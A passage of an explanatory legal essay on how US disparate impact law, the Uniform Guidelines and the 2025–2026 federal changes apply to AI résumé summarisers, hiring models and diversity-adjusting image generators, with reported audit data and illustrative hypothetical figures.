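The chain cannot rely on the vendor's marketing, because the Guidelines rule out promotional literature and a seller's reputation as evidence of validity. They allow an employer to use a validation study from elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough. But a vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year, and a study of last year's version is weak evidence about the text that recruiters now read. The chain would need to keep a fixed set of applications and repeat at least the accuracy checks on them after each model change.

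### A specialised model against general ones

The July 2025 study *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* provides an example of validation data for a language model. It compared nine general models with Match Score, a model trained specifically on hiring data. All four authors worked for Eightfold.ai, which makes Match Score, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

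The researchers took about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They removed names and other personal details from the résumés, and the sample prompt they published included an instruction not to judge anyone on race, gender or other protected traits. Each model scored how well the candidate suited the job. The researchers then compared the scores with each candidate's actual outcome, counting an on-site interview, an offer or a hire as success.

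The table below gives two of the three accuracy measures they reported. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model scores a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The F1 score describes accuracy at one cut-off, here the median. It combines the share of selected candidates who succeeded with the share of successful candidates the model selected.

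| Model | AUC | F1 | Lowest ratio for any racial group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.753 | 0.957 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.749 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.746 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.710 | 0.809 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.705 | 0.640 |

For eight of the nine general models, at least one racial group had a ratio below 0.8. Since the models saw no names, the differences must have come from the rest of the résumé, but the study cannot show whether they came from real qualifications or from wording that is more common in one group.

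A plaintiff could present Match Score as a less discriminatory alternative to GPT-4.1, because the two have nearly equal F1 scores and Match Score's lowest ratio is much higher. An employer could answer that the lowest ratio for GPT-4o was for Native American applicants and had a margin of error of 0.071, so the true figure could be above 0.8. More importantly, "success" in this study means that an employer liked the candidate, not that the candidate did the job well, so a model can predict employers' choices accurately because it has learned their prejudices.

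Match Score may also have had an advantage if recruiters saw its scores when choosing whom to interview, because the scores would then have influenced the outcomes they were meant to predict. The study does not report whether this happened. It also tested scores rather than summaries, and the general models it tested are now old. The study is useful evidence for including specialised models in the comparison, but it would not validate either kind of model for the hospital chain's clerical jobs.

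### Model multiplicity and the duty to search

Many different models can perform a task equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. If two models each misjudge 150 out of 1,000 applicants, they have the same accuracy, but they may be wrong about entirely different people and so disagree on as many as 300. One model's mistakes may harm Black applicants far more often than the other's.

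In the Eightfold data, for example, five of the general models had an AUC of 0.76, but their lowest ratios for a racial group ranged from 0.640 to 0.786. Some of that spread is chance, and some may reflect how many candidates each model passed at its median. An employer choosing among the five on accuracy alone would still have had no reason to avoid the one with the lowest ratio.

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Logan Koepke, Pauline Kim and colleagues rely on multiplicity to argue that companies using predictive models in areas such as employment, housing and credit should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. If a less discriminatory model of equal quality usually exists, a company that stops at the first accurate one is likely to cause a disparity it could have avoided. The company holds the data and builds or buys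 the model, so it can search much more easily than a rejected applicant.

Title VII does not state a duty to investigate alternatives, and it puts the burden of demonstrating one on the plaintiff. The Guidelines come closer to stating such a duty. Under section 3B, an employer choosing between two "substantially equally valid" procedures should use the one with the smaller adverse impact, and any validation study should include an investigation of alternatives. An employer who validated a summariser without trying another prompt would therefore not have followed the Guidelines. However, courts need not treat the Guidelines as binding, and the Justice Department now favours a narrower version of every step of the disparate impact test.

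Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun showed how to carry out the search for credit models in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). They treat it as a problem in optimisation:

minimise the gap between groups, subject to: error rates no higher than the lender can accept

For linear models, which add up weighted factors such as income and debt, the method either finds a model with a smaller gap or proves that none exists within that class. A lender can use such a proof to refute a plaintiff's claim. No such proof is available for a summariser, because the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. The hospital chain could show only that it had searched sensibly and kept a record.

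### What another prompt or model would change

The applicant can test several alternatives by running the same 4,000 résumés again. Suppose her expert obtains these results, with coverage as the measure of quality:

| Change | White applicants invited | Black applicants invited | Ratio | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14% | 0.70 | 80% |
| Names hidden from the model | 20% | 15% | 0.75 | 80% |
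| Different model, same prompt | 20% | 16% | 0.80 | 77% |
| No instruction about employment gaps | 20% | 17% | 0.85 | 80% |
| Checklist of job requirements instead of prose | 19% | 17% | 0.89 | 86% |

Hiding names reduces the gap only to the extent that names affect the model's output. It removed most of the gap in the name-blind check by Zollo and colleagues, where the résumés were otherwise identical, but large gaps remained in the Eightfold study, where the résumés differed in other ways. Changing the temperature may help less, because a lower setting makes the summaries more consistent without necessarily changing which facts they emphasise.

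Such tests make the third step more promising for plaintiffs than it used to be. In the 1970s, someone challenging a written test had to find or develop another test and show that it predicted performance, which could take years. The nine general models in the Eightfold study cost between $0.80 and $21 per 1,000 evaluations, so at similar prices the expert could generate a new set of 4,000 summaries for about $3 to $84. Measuring what recruiters do with the summaries costs more, because reading one set takes 67 hours at a minute per summary.

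A cheap alternative is also hard for an employer to reject. In *Watson*, four justices considered cost relevant to whether an alternative is as effective, and deleting a sentence from a prompt costs almost nothing. If the applicant's lawyer sends the table to the hospital chain and the chain keeps the old prompt, the applicant will have good evidence that the chain refused the alternative, which Title VII requires her to prove.

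The alternative may also be an extra step. When the Boston police drug-testing case returned to the First Circuit in 2016, the court accepted that the hair test was job-related but let the officers pursue a claim that the department should have followed positive results with random urine tests. The equivalent here would be requiring recruiters to open the full résumé before rejecting anyone. That would probably reduce the gap, but recruiters would lose much of the time that the summaries save.

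### When is an alternative equally effective?

The hospital chain will say that the applicant has not shown that any of these alternatives serves its needs as well. The parties can compare how well each version of a pass-or-fail test predicts performance, but they may disagree about what to measure for text. The second model in the table omits slightly more facts, which may or may not affect who gets hired. Recruiters may dislike the checklist even though it is more complete. The overlap scores in the Zollo experiment were nearly the same for summaries that led to different decisions, so a measure of text quality can miss what matters to the business.

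Measuring later results is more convincing but needs a lot of data. Suppose the chain judges its summaries by the share of interviewed applicants who receive an offer, which is now 25 per cent. With about 680 interviews under each version, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points. The chain could say that the alternative might reduce that share by four points, and the applicant could not rule that out. If courts demanded proof of exact equality, almost no alternative would qualify. It would be fairer for the chain to state how large a loss would matter and why, and for the applicant to show that the likely loss is smaller. The chain should not be able to hold the alternative to a stricter standard than it applied when it bought the product.

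A fix that works in testing may also fail on other applications. Suppose an expert tries 50 prompts that all have the same true gap of six points, each on a separate batch of résumés, and chance typically moves a measured gap by 1.2 points. The smallest measured gap among the 50 will on average be about 3.3 points, although the prompt that produced it is no better than the others. Selecting a prompt this way is d-hacking by a plaintiff, so the expert should retest the chosen prompt on new applications.

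Even if an alternative prompt really does work better for clerical jobs, it may not do so for nursing jobs or after the vendor next changes the model. This is a good reason to test the alternative for each type of job. But such changes can affect the existing prompt just as much, so they are a weak reason to keep it. The applicant needs to show only that the alternative works better for the jobs in her case.

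### Outputs with no decision to defend

In use (c), where a story or picture feeds no decision about a person, the employer's defence has no clear counterpart because there is no job for the output to relate to. A developer could argue that users want a particular kind of picture, but courts have been wary of similar arguments in employment. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a federal appeals court held that passengers' preference for women did not justify an airline's policy of hiring only women as cabin crew. The comparison is loose, because *Diaz* concerned intentional discrimination and a preference about fictional surgeons is much less harmful.

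Zollo and colleagues look to newer rules on AI to deal with representational harms. Those rules could borrow the search for less discriminatory alternatives more easily than any other step of the disparate impact test, because it requires neither an applicant nor a job. Before releasing a new version of a chatbot, a developer could compare several candidates on how useful their stories are and how often they repeat stereotypes, then record why it chose one over the others. OpenAI's comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning shows that such differences can be measured.

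The developer would still have to define what makes an alternative equally good. Adding variety to an image generator's pictures of "a surgeon" might leave them just as useful to the user, but the same change would make pictures of a surgeon in London in 1850 inaccurate. The developer would miss this problem if it compared alternatives using only modern prompts, so it would also have to test historical and other specific requests.

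## Whether disparate impact liability still applies, and whether outputs may be corrected by race or sex

As of December 2026, Title VII still makes employers liable for unjustified disparate impact. But the federal government has largely stopped enforcing that part of the law, and the Justice Department considers the usual reading of that part unconstitutional. The department's argument also affects what an employer may do after an audit, because anyone who adjusts a model to close a racial gap is taking race into account.

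### Federal action since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to Banks and colleagues, it also told them to reconsider pending cases that relied on the doctrine and explore whether federal law could override state protections.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect depends on what each agency can do on its own. In September 2025 the EEOC told its field offices to close all investigations of disparate impact charges by the end of the month. Seyfarth reports that the agency also cut the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, who would have been essential to any case about an AI hiring tool.

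Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its Title VI regulations, which affects state and local agencies, schools, nonprofits and contractors, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). Private plaintiffs cannot replace this enforcement, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that they may not sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

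In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued two opinions. In the one on credit, dated 12 June, it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate impact liability, which supports the federal rule of April 2026. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised such claims under that statute in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015).

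### The Justice Department's argument on Title VII

The other opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), is dated 9 June and responds to a request from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It starts from the premise that the Constitution and Title VII both guarantee equal treatment, not equal outcomes. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability for outcomes has a reason to change its decisions to even out results across groups. The opinion treats that pressure as unconstitutional because the government may not push employers into racial discrimination that the government itself could not carry out.

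The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion then turns to voting law for a solution. In 1982 Congress amended the Voting Rights Act so that plaintiffs could win by showing discriminatory results. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Supreme Court held that the amended section creates liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office reads Title VII the same way, relying on constitutional avoidance, the principle that lawyers should prefer a plausible reading of a statute that raises no serious constitutional doubt. On this reading, disparate impact is only a method of detecting probable intent, the narrower of the two theories that the Federal Judicial Center found in *Griggs*.

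*Griggs* is an awkward precedent for that reading, because the employer lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The opinion responds that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests showed at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is a reasonable account of the facts, but the Supreme Court did not give it as the reason for its decision.

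### A narrower version of each step

The opinion would make every step of a claim harder for the plaintiff, for example in a suit against the hospital chain that gives recruiters AI summaries of résumés.

From the first complaint onward, the plaintiff would have to identify a specific practice and allege facts showing that it caused the gap. Courts already require much of this. This is hard when the practice is a vendor's hidden prompt, because the rejected applicant needs the facts before a court has ordered anyone to disclose them. The opinion doesn't discuss the statute's exception for processes that cannot be separated for analysis, which might help the applicant.

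Business necessity would become much easier to show. The chain would only have to show that the summaries are "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and saving recruiters' time would probably be enough. The opinion also presumes that common selection procedures are job-related, including aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, the two kinds of requirement that Duke Power failed to justify in *Griggs*. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" job-relatedness, which seems hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favour.

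A less discriminatory alternative would have to serve the employer just as well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer's assessment should normally prevail. The chain could nearly always call the matter debatable, because even hundreds of interviews would not let it rule out a modest fall in its offer rate. The opinion quotes *Wards Cove* for the requirement of equal effectiveness, although Congress later restored the law on alternatives to what it was the day before that decision. The quoted words come from an earlier case, *Watson*, where only four justices joined that part of the opinion.

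The opinion does not cover age discrimination, because the Constitution gives age much less protection than race. It therefore does not affect the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*. It also accepts that statistics can be evidence of intentional discrimination, so a gap found by an audit would still be relevant in court under the government's theory.

### The former officials' reply

On 1 July 2026, a group of former federal officials, including former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. They called the DOJ opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance; Former Agency Leaders Call DOJ's Disparate Impact Opinion* (2026).

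Their best argument, which Bains also makes, is that a practice can "tend to deprive" people of opportunities without anyone intending it. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that the doctrine makes employers decide by race. They add that *Callais* concerned the deliberate drawing of electoral districts by race, which is very different from using a hiring test.

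The former officials are less convincing when they argue that past Supreme Court decisions raise no equal protection concerns. The Court expressly left the constitutional question open in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), and in *Inclusive Communities* it said that liability based on a statistical disparity alone might raise serious constitutional questions. But the EEOC's traditional three-step test does not impose liability on that basis, because an employer always has the chance to justify the practice.

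In their rebuttal, the former officials also describe disparate impact as "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated decision systems for unjustified barriers. They think the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools that nobody has validated. The hospital chain, for example, could then defend its summaries without showing that they help recruiters pick better clerks.

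### Why private suits continue

An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not bind courts or amend Title VII. The statute lets individuals sue once they have filed a charge with the EEOC and received a right-to-sue notice. When the EEOC closed its disparate impact investigations in 2025, it issued these notices to the people who had filed charges.

Private plaintiffs are at a disadvantage without the EEOC's help. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, while a private plaintiff must usually survive a motion to dismiss before obtaining them. Hiring an expert to rerun thousands of résumés also costs money, and a plaintiff cannot recover compensatory or punitive damages for disparate impact. One woman sued the EEOC in October 2025 for closing the investigation of her charge.

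Private defendants can also use the government's arguments, and Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that they will. A trial judge could not easily accept those arguments, because they conflict with *Griggs* and the Civil Rights Act of 1991, but the Supreme Court could. Until it does, an employer that stops checking its tools because of the opinion is taking a considerable risk, since applicants it rejects today may sue under a later administration or before a court that rejects the government's theory.

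### The Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC is withdrawing the 1978 Guidelines in two parts. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to rescind the interpretive part, which contains the four-fifths rule and validation instructions, through a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The recordkeeping part needs a separate rule, which was still at the proposal stage in July. DirectEmployers (2026) reports that on 24 June the White House renewed approval of the recordkeeping requirements, unchanged, until June 2029.

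Law360 reported in October that the EEOC had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. The final rule was planned for November but had not appeared by early December, so the Guidelines remain in effect.

The four agencies that wrote the Guidelines do not have to act together. According to the EEOC's summary of its plan, rescinding the Guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret them. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, citing the June opinion. It kept the requirements that federal employment practices be job-related and based on sound job analysis.

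Rescission would leave both the plaintiff's claim and the employer's defence in the statute. Employers would lose an official method for proving the defence, and National Law Review regards it as an open question whether courts would still treat the validation principles as persuasive. Courts probably would for a while, because the principles come from decades of research on testing and from earlier cases. They would have less reason to keep using the 0.8 threshold, because its authority has always come mainly from the agencies' promise to use it. An auditor who cites the threshold after January 2027 might be able to defend it only as customary practice.

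### State and European law

States can impose liability whatever the EEOC does. Many have been amending their laws to make disparate impact a statutory claim, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. California's employment regulations have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and they make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant in a lawsuit. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules under its Law Against Discrimination in December 2025. An Illinois amendment in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in hiring and other employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group.

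Colorado passed a broader law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but in 2025 it postponed the law until the end of June 2026 while legislators reconsidered its contents. Descriptions of the 2024 text may therefore be unreliable for employers there.

A court ruling that adopted the Justice Department's reading of Title VII would not affect state disparate impact statutes. But if the Supreme Court held that disparate impact liability itself violates equal protection, state laws would be vulnerable too, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds the states directly.

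European Union law on indirect discrimination has no four-fifths rule or other fixed ratio that defines a "particular disadvantage". An employer can justify a practice that causes such a disadvantage only if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Claimants do not always need statistics. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex discrimination case, 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met a condition for bringing unfair dismissal claims, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice did not think that gap looked considerable on its face, but it said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. An auditor who tests a hiring model for use in Europe should therefore report results over time and not treat 0.8 as a safe level.

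### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

An employer that finds a gap will usually want to reduce it. *Ricci* is the main American precedent on when doing so becomes disparate treatment.

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion to captain and lieutenant. On the captain's exam, 64 per cent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 per cent of Black candidates and the same share of Hispanic candidates, so the ratio of each group's pass rate to the white pass rate was 0.59. On the lieutenant's exam, the ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate impact suit, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

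The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. The city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who scored well, and Title VII allows that only if the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The failed four-fifths test was enough for a prima facie case, but the Court held that this was far from a strong basis. New Haven would also have needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had turned down an equally valid test with a smaller impact.

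An employer whose audit reports only a ratio of 0.59 is in much the same position as New Haven. It knows there is a gap, but not whether it would lose a lawsuit over it. Before discarding results, it would need evidence on the later steps, such as a failed validation study or another prompt that works equally well in repeated tests.

*Ricci* left employers more freedom before a test is given. The Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, while it designs a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. Banks and colleagues note that one can also read the decision narrowly because New Haven discarded the results after candidates had taken the exam, which many had studied for over several months.

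### The colour-blindness argument

Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* went further than the majority. He argued that disparate impact law often requires employers to examine the racial results of their policies and make decisions because of those results, and that such decisions are discriminatory. He predicted a "war" between disparate impact and equal protection.

The Supreme Court's recent cases favour his side. The Court has increasingly rejected the idea that the Constitution should treat racial classifications meant to help a disadvantaged group more leniently than those meant to harm one. In June 2026, five weeks after *Callais*, a majority referred approvingly to "our colorblind Constitution", the first time a majority had done so, according to Banks and colleagues. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a neutral policy is intentional discrimination if the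 employer adopts it to alter the racial balance. It cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case, but a majority of the Court has never adopted that view.

Banks and colleagues apply this reasoning to an employer that finds its screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer could retrain the model on reweighted data, or switch to a somewhat less accurate model that narrows the gap. They think a court following *Ricci* could regard either response as racial discrimination.

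They reply that ignoring race does not make a model neutral, because the model can still reproduce racial disparities from other data, as in their lending example. The only person who considers race is the one who notices the disparity and tries to reduce it, so colour-blindness would forbid the correction and leave the disparity in place. They warn that the doctrine threatens institutions' ability "to police themselves".

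This is a good objection to colour-blindness as a policy, but unlikely to persuade the present Court. The Court already knows that neutral rules can have unequal effects and has held since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution permits them. Banks and colleagues largely accept this and say their account of the law is descriptive. An employer needs a narrower argument based on exactly what it did with its audit results.

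The Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private companies, so a city like New Haven must satisfy both the Constitution and Title VII, while a private hospital chain must satisfy only Title VII and other statutes. A constitutional ruling could still change how courts read those statutes.

### Measuring a gap

Calculating selection rates by race does not disadvantage any applicant. Ogletree, an employment law firm, describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method, not a theory of liability, and the same numbers can support a claim of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that use. It objects that the government, through the Guidelines, pressures employers to study the racial effects of nearly everything they do, but it does not argue that measuring those effects is itself unlawful.

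The larger risk is that an employer measures a gap, does nothing and later has to hand the figures to a plaintiff. National Law Review suggests having lawyers direct the analysis so that it stays confidential. That protects the employer, but applicants and regulators learn nothing from an audit they cannot see. An employer also cannot easily keep an audit secret and then rely on it in court as proof that its tool is fair.

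### Choosing among models

Suppose the hospital chain compares prompts before its next round of hiring and removes the instruction to mention gaps in employment. In the expert's tests, this narrowed the disparity without reducing coverage of job-relevant facts. The chain would apply the new prompt to everyone, and no applicant would lose a result already earned. It could also give a reason for the change unrelated to race, since it had never shown that the instruction helped recruiters.

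The Justice Department's theory is hard to apply to such a case. The opinion treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity as grounds for inferring discrimination, so adopting that alternative must be lawful. Yet the opinion also condemns neutral policies adopted to change the racial balance, and an employer that picks the alternative for its smaller disparity seems to be doing just that. The two positions are consistent only if removing a barrier that serves no purpose is different from pursuing a particular racial mix. That distinction is sensible, and it protects an employer that chooses the model with the smaller disparity from among equally good ones.

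The employer has less protection when it gives up quality to narrow the gap. In the same tests, a different model with the original prompt also narrowed the gap, but its summaries left out slightly more of the relevant facts. If the chain chose that model solely for its ratio, a rejected white applicant could argue that the chain had accepted worse summaries to achieve racial balance.

Retraining is harder to classify. A developer might give extra weight to the records of successful Black employees because the training data include few of them. Race affects the training, but the finished model does not receive any applicant's race and applies one rule to everybody. Banks and colleagues cite scholars on both sides. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang argued in 2020 that courts would probably treat most methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action, while Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that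 race-aware correction of a model involves no racial classification and should not face the strictest constitutional review. Kim's argument is persuasive when the weights correct unrepresentative data, but weaker when the developer keeps adjusting them until the groups' selection rates match, because the developer is then aiming for racial balance regardless of the data.

The chain would be safer waiting until the next hiring round to switch prompts, unless the audit had found something worse than a gap in rates. If it switched halfway through a round and rescored everyone, some applicants would lose interviews they had been about to receive, which is close to what happened in New Haven.

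If a correspondence audit shows that a model's answer changes when only the name on a résumé changes, the model is already treating people differently by race or sex. An employer that then hides names from the model, or replaces the model, is removing unequal treatment. New Haven had no such evidence about its exams. Matched-pair results are therefore more useful than an adverse-impact ratio to an employer that has to defend a correction.

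In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII gives members of majority groups the same protection as everyone else. Many newer models slightly favour Black or female names, so correcting one of them may help white or male applicants. An employer that does this should need the same evidence as one whose correction helps Black or female applicants.

### Changing outputs by group

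The clearest violation is treating one group's outputs differently after the model has produced them. Section 703(l) of Title VII, which the Civil Rights Act of 1991 added, forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

This rules out setting a lower cut-off for one group to equalise pass rates. In the earlier example, the two groups' average scores differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, and 6.7 per cent of the higher-scoring group passed the strict cut-off, compared with 4.0 per cent of the other. An employer could equalise these rates by lowering the second group's cut-off by a quarter of a standard deviation. But about 39 of every 1,000 applicants in the higher-scoring group would then be rejected even though applicants of another race passed with the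 same score or a lower one.

For text, the equivalent would be an instruction to write more favourable summaries of Black applicants. A summary might not count as the result of a "test" under section 703(l), but the instruction would be ordinary disparate treatment anyway. An instruction to leave out adjectives such as "driven" for every applicant would not be disparate treatment, even if it also narrowed the gap.

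Employers have one limited defence. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans, which must be temporary and must not unnecessarily harm other workers. Both decisions still stand, but the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on such plans, effective 6 July 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing they relied on the guidelines in good faith. A permanent adjustment built into a model would have been hard to defend under *Weber* even before the rescission.

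### Prompts that diversify images

Some image generators change the user's request. If a user asks for "a surgeon", the software may add words such as "woman" or "South Asian" to some requests so that the images show a wider mix of people. This uses race and sex far more explicitly than choosing between two hiring models does. But the people in the images are imaginary, so no real surgeon loses a job because of the change.

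Title VII therefore largely does not apply to an ordinary request to an image generator, and the Equal Protection Clause does not bind a private developer. A user may have a good complaint about accuracy, as with Gemini's pictures of Nazi soldiers, but not a claim of employment discrimination. The colour-blindness argument is also weaker here, because its legal force depends on someone treating a real person worse because of race, which the pictures alone do not involve.

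Some uses of the system may affect a real person. If a developer varied the quality of its pictures by the user's race, that user would be a victim of disparate treatment. Employers and landlords face a separate risk, because federal law restricts job and housing advertisements that indicate a preference for one group. Pictures of a mix of people are unlikely to indicate such a preference, but a company's recruitment pictures might if a prompt had removed every white man from them.

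The government can also influence these prompts as a customer. In a July 2025 executive order, the president called for accuracy and ideological neutrality in AI models bought by federal agencies, and criticised a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A developer that wants federal contracts has a commercial reason to limit automatic diversification, although no discrimination statute requires it to.

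Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by testing the generator without adding words to users' prompts, and by improving its training data where the pictures exaggerate an existing imbalance. If they still add words, they can let users turn the feature off and limit it to requests that leave the person's identity open. A request for a picture of the signing of the Declaration of Independence would not qualify, because the signers are known.
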